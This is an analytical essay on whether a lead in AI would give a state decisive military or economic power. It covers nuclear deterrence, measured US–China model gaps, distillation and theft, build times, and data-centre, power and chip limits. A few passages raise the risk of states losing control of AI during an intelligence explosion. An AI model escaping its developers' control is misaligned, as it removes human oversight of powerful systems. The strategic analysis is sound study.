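# Why a lead in AI may not bring decisive military or economic power

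## The claim that an AI lead brings decisive power

Many officials, AI developers and strategists expect the first state or company with far better AI than its rivals to be able to dominate them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the policy institute RAND, calls this an expected "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" and describes the all-out race driven by this expectation as a serious risk to the United States in itself. People expect this advantage to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

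Private companies have built most AI so far, but the arguments are mostly about states, in practice the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give one reason in *The Manhattan Trap*. They expect the first superintelligence project to need so many resources that only wealthy states in control of laboratories, data centres and chip plants could attempt it. A company in the lead would also have no army and be subject to a government's laws.

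A capability lead is the time by which one actor's best AI is ahead of a rival's. If a Chinese laboratory matches in October what an American one released in April, the American lead is six months. It is not obvious how such a lead would translate into military or economic power, and no one seems to have settled how long it would have to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a longer American lead over China how long would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and she inferred from the policies on offer that the working answer was "the larger, the better".

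### What counts as decisive

The strongest version of the claim is that an AI lead brings what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term for a set of technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. A state that used AI to win a regional war, or to capture most of the world market in medicines, would gain a great deal but still fall far short of that definition, taken literally.

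Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives a more testable definition, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

Nuclear weapons have this central place because of deterrence, which means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. A guest on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours pointed out that a stronger state finds it hard to fully impose its political preferences on a nuclear-armed rival that keeps this ability. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) notes that a successful first strike against nuclear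 forces could begin and end a great-power war within hours, because the defender would have nothing left to retaliate with.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, also bases its main distinction on whether nuclear deterrence holds. Under "subnuclear dominance," a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but deterrence still holds. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals' fate subject to one state's will. The paper's examples of subnuclear weapons include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. For a monopoly, a state would want something stronger, such as sensors that expose submarines, a way to pinpoint mobile missile launchers, or a missile shield good enough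 to stop a rival from striking back.

Much confusion comes from conflating subnuclear dominance with monopoly. Evidence that AI helps armies win battles supports the expectation of subnuclear dominance but has little bearing on monopoly. Some worries about an AI lead concern neither. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers to watch and repress people, and that powerful AI could remove this dependency. A government could gain this power over its own citizens while trailing its foreign rivals.

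### The case for decisiveness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins by arguing that superintelligence would mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. He expects them to develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He compares this to an army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic jets and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

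A century of military progress in a decade is ten years of progress per calendar year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence amounts to twenty or thirty years in weapons, which is the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. But a three-month lead amounts to only two and a half years, and armies routinely fight with equipment far older than that. The size of the advantage depends mostly on the assumed rate. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, even a three-year lead would amount to six years of weapons progress.

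Aschenbrenner also expects robots to automate physical labour, making growth in the tens of percent a year plausible. Within a decade at most, he expects the leader's economy to far outstrip everyone else's. Robot factories would then produce weapons in quantities no rival could match ("millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones"). He thinks a superintelligent power could probably also take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. Better sensors would locate even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage the rival's nuclear forces, and factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

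His industrial argument doesn't cover a lead of only months, so he makes a different one. It depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within weeks or months. The leading side might then win before deploying its AI widely, by shutting down the rival's military through hacking, by using a limited number of drones to threaten the rival's leaders with instant death, or by using new biological weapons. The two arguments are independent. Evidence that drone factories take years to build counts strongly against the industrial argument but has little bearing on the claim about hacking.

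Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much "the many frictions" would slow things down, but he argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike advances. That seems right about weapons, since the coalition that won the 1991 Gulf War had no such advances. It is less convincing as an answer to the problem of delay, because a one-year delay can use up a one-year lead even when the weapon is ordinary.

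Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but attach more conditions to it. They see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and they suggest that a nation with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They also argue that the basis of economic power would change. A state's influence used to rest on its wealth and population. Capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, in effect turning capital into labour, so power would come to depend on how good a country's AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. They do not recommend a bid for monopoly, however, and expect rivals to sabotage any such bid, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

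Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a weaker claim. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which Katzke and Futerman quote, he called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, leaving the United States without a military equal, but Russia kept a nuclear arsenal too large for any American president to disregard. Amodei's phrase therefore fits permanent subnuclear dominance better than Bostrom's world domination, and permanence would be the hardest part to achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), from which Qian quotes, he again wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", but this time so that they can slow their own development without China overtaking them. One can accept this reason for wanting a lead and still doubt that a lead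 would let anyone rule the world.

The commentator Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he says Amodei doesn't explain how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, or why models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances.

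### Two conditions

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing, but they provide part of what Bauschard asks for. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a "decisive military advantage" over states without it, and work out what that assumption involves.

The argument for racing to lead in AI depends, first, on AI bringing an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, a single development that shifts the balance of power as the atomic bomb did. If better AI improved weapons gradually, other states would run their own projects and stay roughly level. The leader would pull away only if nobody impeded it, which seems unlikely. Gradual progress would also let rivals see early where the leader's project was heading, giving them time to interfere.

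Superintelligence would also have to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. A state that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation has not been decisively defeated, even if it has lost its tanks and aircraft. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls nuclear deterrence the most important element of the AGI race, ahead of AGI itself.

Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence for their analysis because it gives the clearest case for meeting these conditions. They note that a state might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if it hadn't led in developing it. If AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, goes further, arguing that AI is a continuous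 technology with no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and that the economic gains go to whoever spreads it across industries first. That describes AI so far reasonably well, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, which would be the kind of threshold the article says doesn't exist.

Smaller gains do not require either condition. A state could win a limited war with drones that had improved gradually, as long as its opponent was slower to adopt them, and the nuclear balance would not affect the outcome.

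### From a lead to power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) offers a framework that goes beyond weapons. Its author, Jacob Stokes, works on China and Asian security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could alter the balance between the United States and China, which Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises:

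- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of the systems
- wider political consequences

Not every item on the list favours the leader, since a state that loses control of its own AI may end up weaker because it developed the technology first.

Stokes mainly cautions that having AGI would not automatically bring supremacy. A state would have to turn it into growth, political influence and military strength. In practice, that means using AI on a large scale at a bearable cost, because an excellent interceptor design does little for a country that can afford only a few dozen interceptors. Stokes also observes that China has not made AGI a formal national goal and is investing in robotics and "embodied AI", meaning AI in machines that act on the physical world. A country that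 invests this way could trail in models and still be well placed to use the ones it has.

The Modern War Institute at West Point describes two ways in which superintelligence might reward the first mover. One is a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems. The other is a surge in science and industry that shifts the international distribution of power. On either path, five things lie between a better model and an obedient rival:

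1. The leader has to hold the lead. Rivals can copy, steal or independently reach the same capability.
2. It has to build what its AI designs. The build time runs from having a working design to having enough of the thing in use to matter, and a rival with faster factories can arrive first even if it got the design later.
3. It has to absorb the result into its armed forces or its economy. For a weapon, what counts is the window of advantage, the period in which the leader has fielded a new capability and the rival has no answer to it. A countermeasure can close that window, and it may be as simple as netting or decoys.
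4. It has to avoid retaliation, both while it is still building and after it has struck. Nuclear weapons are the gravest form of this, but sabotage and trade cut-offs also count.
5. It has to obtain obedience. Blacking out a country's power grid is a different thing from getting its government to follow orders.

It is easy to overrate a claim that depends on several steps all succeeding. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view can fairly reply that the steps are far from independent. An AI able to design a drone that no radar can see could probably also plan the factory, train the crews and help search for submarines, so a state that completed the early steps would be likely to complete the later ones. An attack by hacking would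 also avoid most of the construction. This reply is stronger for steps that are mainly problems of intelligence than for those that depend on things like pouring concrete or a cornered leader's decision whether to launch.

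## How long a lead lasts compared with the time needed to use it

Since 2023 the best AI model has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single model usually leads for less time than the gap between the two countries. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

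Whether a lead in AI is long enough to matter depends on how much time the leader needs to turn better AI into something usable, and how much time a rival needs to respond. Seven months could be plenty for a cyberattack but is very little for building a fleet of warships.

### The latest measurements

Most recent measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

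In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. Other ways of measuring the gap in the same data make it longer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. This test is lenient toward open models, because one counts as level if it beats the older closed model in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

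The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts those models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and it got only about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, but long attacks seem closer to what a military would want. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models,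 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The measured size of a lead can depend as much on the test as on the model. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, whereas its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the same model about eight months behind across a wider set of subjects. Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, drew attention in July 2026 by beating the best American models in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. Until then, estimates of a lead of six to twelve months had reassured American policymakers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Its overall ranking also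 fell, from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The newest figures conflict on whether the American lead is shrinking or growing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in early October that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. However, only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese, and the percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on the test are rising. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and suggested that the Chinese lag might grow to nine.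 It gave scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on a different index, whose makers had recently changed their tests. A reasonable estimate from these figures is a lead of four to nine months, with large differences between subjects.

### Why public models may misstate the gap between states

The gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States, because Alibaba keeps Qwen 4 closed and some American companies publish their weights. More importantly, these measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Edwards and Emberson note that leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, so the frontier may be further ahead than the index suggests. A Chinese laboratory or a military programme could also have more capable models than those outsiders can test, though there is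 no public evidence of how much more capable.

Benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. This happens without any cheating when companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, as many do, according to *GLM-5.3* in the AI newsletter Interconnects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a less familiar test, which involved reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

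Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A state that had secretly stolen its rival's best model would not be behind at all, though its published models would still look months behind.

Two states with equally good models may still differ in how many copies they can run, which depends on chips and electricity. For military purposes, that number could matter more than a few months' difference in model quality.

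### How followers catch up

Followers benefit from knowing that something can be done, and often from knowing roughly how. Published research and open weights spread this knowledge to everyone at once. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that developers took more than a year to match GPT-4's capability with an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B. In the paper's second example, OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 showed that models could be trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek had a capable open reasoning model four months later.

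People also carry know-how between countries, though so far mostly to the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research Qian cites. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power to offer for experiments. But some prominent people have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, and a few people may be enough to pass on a method.

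A more direct way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, which several Chinese laboratories reject. The Decoder suggests that distillation might help explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at coding than at hacking. A follower can copy only the abilities that users can access in the stronger model, and American companies try to block access to the most dangerous ones.

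Espionage could close the gap faster, because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale whose top level means keeping out the best-resourced state hackers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and doubt that any quick fix could raise them to level four or five within months. A thief would still need chips to run the model and people able to improve it.

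Catching up with the frontier is also easier than pushing it forward. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing work by Brundage and Werner, attribute this to diminishing returns: each further improvement at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last. Lizzi C. Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, similarly says in Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) that American laboratories use enormous amounts of computing power on the frontier, and Chinese developers can learn from the result.

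Most of these methods help a follower stay close to the leader but not overtake it. A laboratory that learns mainly from its rival's finished models will lag by about the time it takes to copy them. That fits the record fairly well, since the Chinese lag has stayed at several months for years, despite repeated announcements that it was about to disappear or become permanent.

### What could widen the gap

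The leader can make copying harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers now hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training an imitator. Tom's Hardware also reports that tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia may have led Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, to delay releases.

A leader could go further and stop releasing its best models, so that rivals would have no outputs from them to learn from. But the leader would lose the revenue, and it would struggle to transform its economy with a model its own companies couldn't use. Secrecy is therefore more practical for developing weapons than for increasing economic growth.

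A change in how companies train models may also favour the leader. Models first learn from a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, which American and Chinese laboratories can both use. Companies then train them further on specialised data and practice tasks. Qian cites an estimate that this second stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. The Chinese industry that supplies this specialised data is much less developed, although Chinese laboratories buy some of it abroad.

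If AI systems took over most AI research, fewer people would need to know how the best models work, so fewer could leak that knowledge or take it to a competitor. But stealing a model would also become more valuable, because the thief could use it to do further AI research.

The biggest change to how long a lead lasts could come from AI speeding up AI research. A leader whose models helped build better models could pull further ahead of a rival that still relied on people. Whether the gap would become decisive depends on how fast and how steadily AI improves.

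### The argument from continuity

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels (CL-1, CL-2 and so on). They question an assumption that people who favour racing seem to make, that at some level, CL-N, AI gives decisive power over anyone with weaker AI, even a rival at CL-(N−1). Very advanced AI could plausibly give a country decisive power over one with only today's AI, but not over one a single level behind. To have that power, the leader might need to reach CL-30 while its rival was still at CL-15. A gap that wide will be hard to open if progress is continuous, with no single decisive step, and rivals can copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work.

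This argument is a good reason not to assume that whoever is first wins, but it depends on the speed of progress, which can be continuous and still very fast. If a rival follows the leader's path six months behind and each new level takes two months, the leader is three levels ahead. The same six-month lead would be worth fifteen levels if each level took about twelve days. That is far faster than any progress so far, but it might happen in a fast takeoff.

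More generally, if *c*(*t*) is the leader's capability at time *t* and the rival follows the same path *L* months later, the gap in capability is

*c*(*t*) − *c*(*t* − *L*)

which is roughly *L* multiplied by the current rate of progress. The lead in months can stay exactly the same while the gap in capability grows enormously. It would then shrink again once the leader's progress slowed and the rival went through its own takeoff. In between, the rival would be unusually exposed, and the leader might use that time to make sure that the rival's takeoff never happened.

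Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate this objection and reply that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would also raise the risk that people lose control of it. A state that has lost control of its AI doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage, however capable that AI is. This gives the leader a reason to doubt that it would benefit, but it doesn't show that the rival would keep up, and it doesn't apply if the leader stays in control. They call none of their considerations conclusive. They leave open whether gains in the efficiency of AI research would run into diminishing returns, and whether better security, helped by AI, could stop theft. They also note that a feedback loop through software alone might behave differently from one that needed new hardware.

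The paper also cites Ding and Dafoe's historical work on general-purpose technologies. In their view, AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, even a large gap in AI capability would give the leader little military advantage until it had used that capability to build weapons.

### The window of advantage

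The following calculation is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. At month 0 the leader obtains AI good enough to design a new weapon. *L* is its capability lead, *B* is the build time, and *C* is the time the rival needs to field a countermeasure once it has the same AI. The leader has its weapon in service at month *B*. The rival gets the AI at month *L* and has its countermeasure at month *L* + *C*. The window of advantage is the time between the two:

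**window = *L* + *C* − *B***

| Lead (*L*) | Build time (*B*) | Countermeasure time (*C*) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36 months | 24 months | None: the countermeasure is ready 6 months before the weapon |
| 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 36 months | 36 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 11 months |

In the first case, the leader has a six-month lead, needs three years for construction, and gets nothing. Slow construction alone doesn't produce this result, as the third case shows. If the countermeasure takes as long to build as the weapon, the advantage arrives three years late but still lasts six months, the same as the original lead. So anyone who argues that a lead won't matter because factories take years to build must also show that the rival's countermeasure takes less time than the weapon. The last case resembles a software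 attack, which needs hardly any construction.

The leader has a window only if the weapon takes less than *L* months longer to build than the countermeasure. At today's measured leads, the leader would have to build the weapon almost as fast as its rival could build the countermeasure. Faster construction would help the leader, even if the rival eventually built faster too. If AI cut both times in the first case to a quarter, the weapon would take 9 months and the countermeasure 6, leaving a window of 3 months.

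The cases so far assume that the rival waits until it has the same AI before it responds. Often it wouldn't need to wait, because new factories, test ranges and supply orders are hard to hide, and the simplest countermeasures require no advanced AI. In the second case, a two-year lead gave the leader a 12-month window. Suppose the rival notices the construction at month 12 and needs 18 months to put up a simple defence. The defence is ready at month 30, before the weapon arrives at month 36, so the leader no longer has a window. A longer lead would not restore it, because even with a lead of five years, the rival would still be ready at month 30. The outcome now depends on whether the rival can finish its defence in the construction time that remains after it notices.

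The leader could try to hide the work, pass it off as civilian industry, or choose a weapon that is expensive to counter. It could also build several weapons at once, forcing the rival to guess which one matters or pay to counter them all. The formula supports sceptics least here, because it describes one weapon and one countermeasure, while a leader with much better AI would keep producing new designs. Its windows of advantage might then follow one another closely enough to amount to a lasting advantage. The formula also assumes that a countermeasure works completely, whereas netting that stops half the drones only narrows the leader's advantage.

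Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and nuclear deterrence, compare the speed of AI progress with the speed at which rivals adapt. Slow progress gives a rival time to notice new weapons and answer them one by one, whereas a fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability" before the rival has adapted. To do so, the takeoff would have to speed up more than just research. If AI designs weapons in days but armies still take years to build and absorb them, the rival keeps most of its time to respond.

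A leader would also have to know that its lead was still large enough to use. It can estimate its own build time fairly well, but it has to guess how far behind the rival's unreleased models are and what countermeasures the rival has begun in secret. If the lead is usable for only three or six months, an error of that length in either guess could lead it to attack a rival whose countermeasures were already in place.

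## Data centres, electricity and chips

Copying a trained model takes almost no resources, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. A leader with a better model therefore gets better work from each copy, but can't necessarily run more copies than its rivals. The amount of AI labour it can use depends on its installed computing capacity, most of which comes from construction that began at least a year earlier.

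People who expect an AI lead to be decisive usually imagine a very large AI workforce. Aschenbrenner thought AI companies could run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" once they had AGI, and *Counting AGIs* lists this estimate alongside several similar ones.

### How many copies a data centre can run

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A chip's value in this unit is its peak operations per second divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

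Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents it then used for running models. It converts GPT-5's daily output, estimated at around 19 trillion tokens (short chunks of text), into human workdays in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which would reduce the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gives the estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

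That is about 15 workers for each H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). If it did nothing but run a model like GPT-5, it could supply

(7,000,000 ÷ 480,000) × 1,112,000 ≈ **16 million workers**

Scaling the confidence interval in the same way gives a range of 900,000 to 700 million workers. There would be fewer separate copies than workers, because a copy can run day and night. At the central estimate, each worker accounts for about $2,200 of the site's $35.8 billion cost and 60 watts of its power. If AI could do most mental work, labour this cheap would be a huge advantage to whoever had it.

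Other methods give lower figures. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, uses market prices to estimate that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. A chip running around the clock would then do the work of six people on eight-hour days, and Colossus 2 would do the work of nearly 7 million. Epoch AI also mentions dividing OpenAI's capacity by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, which gives only about 100,000 workers for the whole company. All of these estimates except the last cover only tasks that AI can already do, and a more capable model might need more computing power for each task.

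Existing data centres may be large enough to speed up AI research dramatically but far too small to run an economy. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, so even the bottom of the range would be an enormous addition. Milkweed counts roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide, and 16 million workers is under 2% of that. Chips would also limit the research, because AI researchers need them to run experiments as well as to run themselves. In 2025, OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing capacity to run models, and the rest went to training and experiments.

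A leader could also add workers by taking over existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing capacity is used for other purposes, such as recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. A government that treated AI as a national emergency could redirect its share of these chips much faster than it could build new data centres, but it would still have to fit its model onto many different machines in different places.

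### What has to be built

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, and spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The year's total would pay for about twenty sites at Colossus 2's price, though not all of it goes to AI. More money doesn't always speed up construction. Microsoft recently lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

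The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing hardware, while Colossus 2 came second with 946 MW. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which compares them with San Diego's average consumption of about 800 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

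Large data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, as GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports from Epoch AI's data. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates, it allows 150 days after the roof is complete for installing racks and connecting the network.

The fastest well-known case is Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's earlier site in Memphis. The company put its first 100,000 chips into an existing appliance factory, which saved it most of the building work, although OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* describes the site as going up "from scratch in 122 days". The table compares Colossus 1 with three other sites, using dates from Epoch AI, including *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for the Chinese site.

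| Site | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, United States | Existing factory, 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, United States | No capacity in February 2025 | 1.1 million H100-equivalents by August 2026 | 17 months |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Land clearing in October 2023 | 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026 | 34 months |
| Meta Hyperion, United States | No capacity in December 2024 | 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for January 2028 | 37 months |

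Construction can sometimes be finished before a lead ends. Colossus 1 had its first 100,000 chips running within four months, and at 15 workers per chip, they could do the work of about 1.5 million people. A leader with spare buildings, spare power and a stock of chips could do the same within a six-month lead. Colossus 2 is a better guide to building at ten times that size. Its target was a gigawatt (1,000 MW) in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026), and it seems to have missed this by a few months.

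**Grid connection.** A finished data centre can't run until it has power, and the grid may not have enough to spare. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports that some American regions have stopped new data-centre construction because their grids and power stations are at their limits. Archdesk (2026), which sells construction software, cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which counted about 16 gigawatts (GW) of data centres due in 2026, with only about 5 GW under construction. By the same count, 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed. Residents can cause delays too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes local opposition to OpenAI's planned site in Michigan and a ban on further data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, where another of its sites is under construction.

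**Turbines and transformers.** Many developers try to avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. For Colossus 2, SpaceXAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. But turbines also have a long waiting list. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the three main makers of large turbines (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) are taking reservations four to five years ahead, and GE Vernova is already selling deliveries for 2031. GE Vernova can make 20 GW of turbines a year and plans to reach 30 GW by 2030. In October it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract, or six and a half years of work at its present rate. Makers of grid equipment, such as the transformers that convert power to a usable voltage, have also sold some of their output years ahead.

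Waits are shorter for some models. In 2025 one manufacturer told S&P Global that waits of one to two years were typical across its range, while an industry source in the same article said the usual wait was five years or more.

Buyers wait longer for a turbine than it takes to build one, so a sufficiently determined buyer can get one sooner by jumping the queue. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive put turbine prices at $790 to $1,800 per kilowatt, depending on the type. Colossus 2 needs perhaps 1.3 GW once cooling and other losses are included, so turbines for the whole site would cost roughly $1–2.4 billion, or 3–7% of what the site cost. Its owner could easily afford to pay twice the market price. A government could go further and order manufacturers to serve data centres first, ahead of the utilities and other traditional buyers that make up about 80% of GE Vernova's turbine customers. But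 neither could quickly make the factories produce much more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI sites will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, which is at least a year of GE Vernova's output.

A new factory for advanced chips takes years to build and equip, so in the short run a leader in AI can only compete for the output of existing factories. Companies have already reserved much of that output. At the end of September, Google alone had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment and other supplies. Servers and networking made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter.

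Fast processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly enough. Epoch AI notes that memory speed often limits how much a model can write when it is working with long documents or conversations, so a shortage of HBM reduces the number of AI workers a data centre can run.

### The United States and China

China has far more electricity than the United States but far fewer good chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about twice as much generating capacity. It has also been adding capacity several times faster in recent years, although much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which don't run all the time.

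Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Chinese chips. It has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but uses 18% as much power, so it needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing. It also cost about two and a half times as much per H100-equivalent. China has enough generating capacity to supply the extra electricity. To match 30 GW of American data centres with sites like Horinger, it would need about 74 GW, or 6% of its generating capacity.

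China would find it much harder to get enough chips. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios imply that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's.

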